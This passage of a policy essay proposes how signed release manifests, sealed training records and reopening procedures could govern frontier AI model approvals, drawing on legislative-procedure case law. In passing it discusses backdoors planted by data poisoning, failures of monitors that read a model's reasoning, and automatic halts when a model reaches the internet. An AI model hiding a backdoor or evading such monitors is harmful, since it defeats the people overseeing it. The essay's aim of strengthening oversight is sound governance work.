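The signature would settle which files an approval covers. A file that did not match the manifest could not run, even if everyone agreed that the board had meant to approve it. This strict rule makes sense because comparing hashes is quick and gives everyone the same answer. The manifest would have to cover the safeguards, system prompt and serving software as well as the weights. Anyone could still argue that a thief had used the key, because that would mean the company had never signed.

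On validity, the signature would create a rebuttable presumption that the right people had approved the release after the required steps. A challenger could rebut this presumption with clear and convincing evidence, such as minutes showing a vote for another checkpoint. Unlike a legislature, the company holds nearly all the relevant records in private. If it could not produce a record it was required to keep, the presumption would no longer apply, because otherwise the company would benefit from keeping fewer records.

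A reviewer assessing the model's fitness would give the signature no weight and would look at test results, incidents and training history.

Before the board could sign, the company would also have to assemble evidence about the process. It would need the hash of each checkpoint it had tested, with an explanation of any difference from the one it wanted to release, and a sealed record of the training data, code and settings, the completed reviews, and any known departures from the plan. The manifest would contain a hash of this evidence, so nobody could add a missing review later. A company that produced the safety documentation OpenAI wants for frontier training runs would already have much of this evidence by the time it had a model to sign.

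### Reopening an approval

The proposal gives different people the power to reopen each question, and asks for different evidence.

| Question | Who may reopen it | Evidence needed | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone able to compare the hashes | A mismatch | The file does not run, and the last approved release can replace it |
| Validity | The board's oversight committee, a regulator or an independent auditor | Clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a mandatory rule | The model runs for a fixed period while the board repairs the defect, unless the missing step was a safety check |
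| Fitness | The same bodies and the company's safety staff | Credible evidence of serious danger, even if it is not yet conclusive | Restrictions in proportion to the danger, up to withdrawal |

Customers, researchers and competitors could send evidence to these bodies but could not reopen an approval themselves. This would prevent a competitor from delaying every release, although the system would be weaker if a regulator ignored good evidence.

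A defective approval would go back to the board, or to the oversight committee if the board had acted in bad faith. Bar-Siman-Tov argues that courts intrude less on a legislature when they review its procedure than when they review a law's content, because the legislature can then pass the same law again by the proper procedure. Similarly, the board could arrange the missing biology test, consider the result and sign the same weights again.

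Small mistakes would not justify reopening an approval. New Jersey's courts disregard "immaterial trivialities", and Israel's Supreme Court intervenes only when a defect "goes to the heart of the process". Under either standard, filing minutes a day late would not be enough to reopen an approval, but a missing safety test would be.

The fixed period for repairs follows the Manitoba decision, in which the court gave the legislature time to correct its mistake. Such a period is reasonable if too few directors attended a vote on a well-tested model. It is much harder to justify if the company skipped a safety check, because nobody knows what the model might do during the delay. In that case, the company should restrict the model or return to the previous release until it has done the check.

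The standard of proof is lower for fitness because restricting a harmless model for a week would inconvenience its users, while leaving a dangerous one in service could cause permanent harm. The evidence will often appear only after release. OpenAI's governance framework allows risk assessments to continue after deployment, when they can draw on monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. METR lists, as a common element of company safety policies, commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the company has safeguards in place.

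The company could make some interim measures automatic. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's systems stop training work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A program can recognise that event reliably, but suspected poisoning requires human judgement, so a named person would need authority to act before an investigation was complete.

After the training accident, for example, the safety staff could stop relying on monitors that read the model's reasoning and suspend any uses that depended on them. In the case of the disputed logs, they could block the suspicious phrase while an auditor reran the part of training that supposedly used the unscreened batch. Returning to the previous release would help only if the company had trained it without that batch. If both models came from the same pretraining run, they might share the backdoor.

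New Jersey's one-year limit would suit challenges to validity, since most procedural defects appear in records that already exist at release. A time limit on challenges to fitness would be dangerous, because a backdoor could remain hidden for longer than any period a regulator might choose. After a British ruling on an Act that allowed six weeks to question certain official orders, The Spectator (1956) called this period "impossibly short" for detecting most fraud.

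Few interim measures would work once a model's weights are published. Publication should therefore need a separate signature, after the company has run the model on its own servers for some time. The company could then withdraw the model if a fault appeared during that period. This would delay open releases and might miss faults that appear only when other people modify the weights, but it would keep the first release reversible.

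### What the rule would cost

Keeping full training records takes storage and staff time. If regulators also required monitoring like OpenAI's, the extra computing could be very expensive for a frontier model. Small developers might be unable to afford either. Auditors would see trade secrets, and customers would have to accept that a model's approval might be overturned months after they had built a product on the model.

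A more basic objection is that nobody knows which facts about training reliably predict danger. In the training accident, the board might have had the faulty setting in its evidence, as one line among thousands, and signed anyway. Requiring that evidence would then have delayed the release and made the approval look more careful without making the model safer.

The objection is largely right about what a board can discover by reading a file. But the engineers found the setting three months later only because the company had kept a record of it. They could not have recovered it from the weights. There is therefore a stronger case for making companies keep and seal the evidence than for making directors study all of it. A regulator could require the sealed record for every release, and a detailed review beforehand only for the most capable models and for weights that a company intends to publish.
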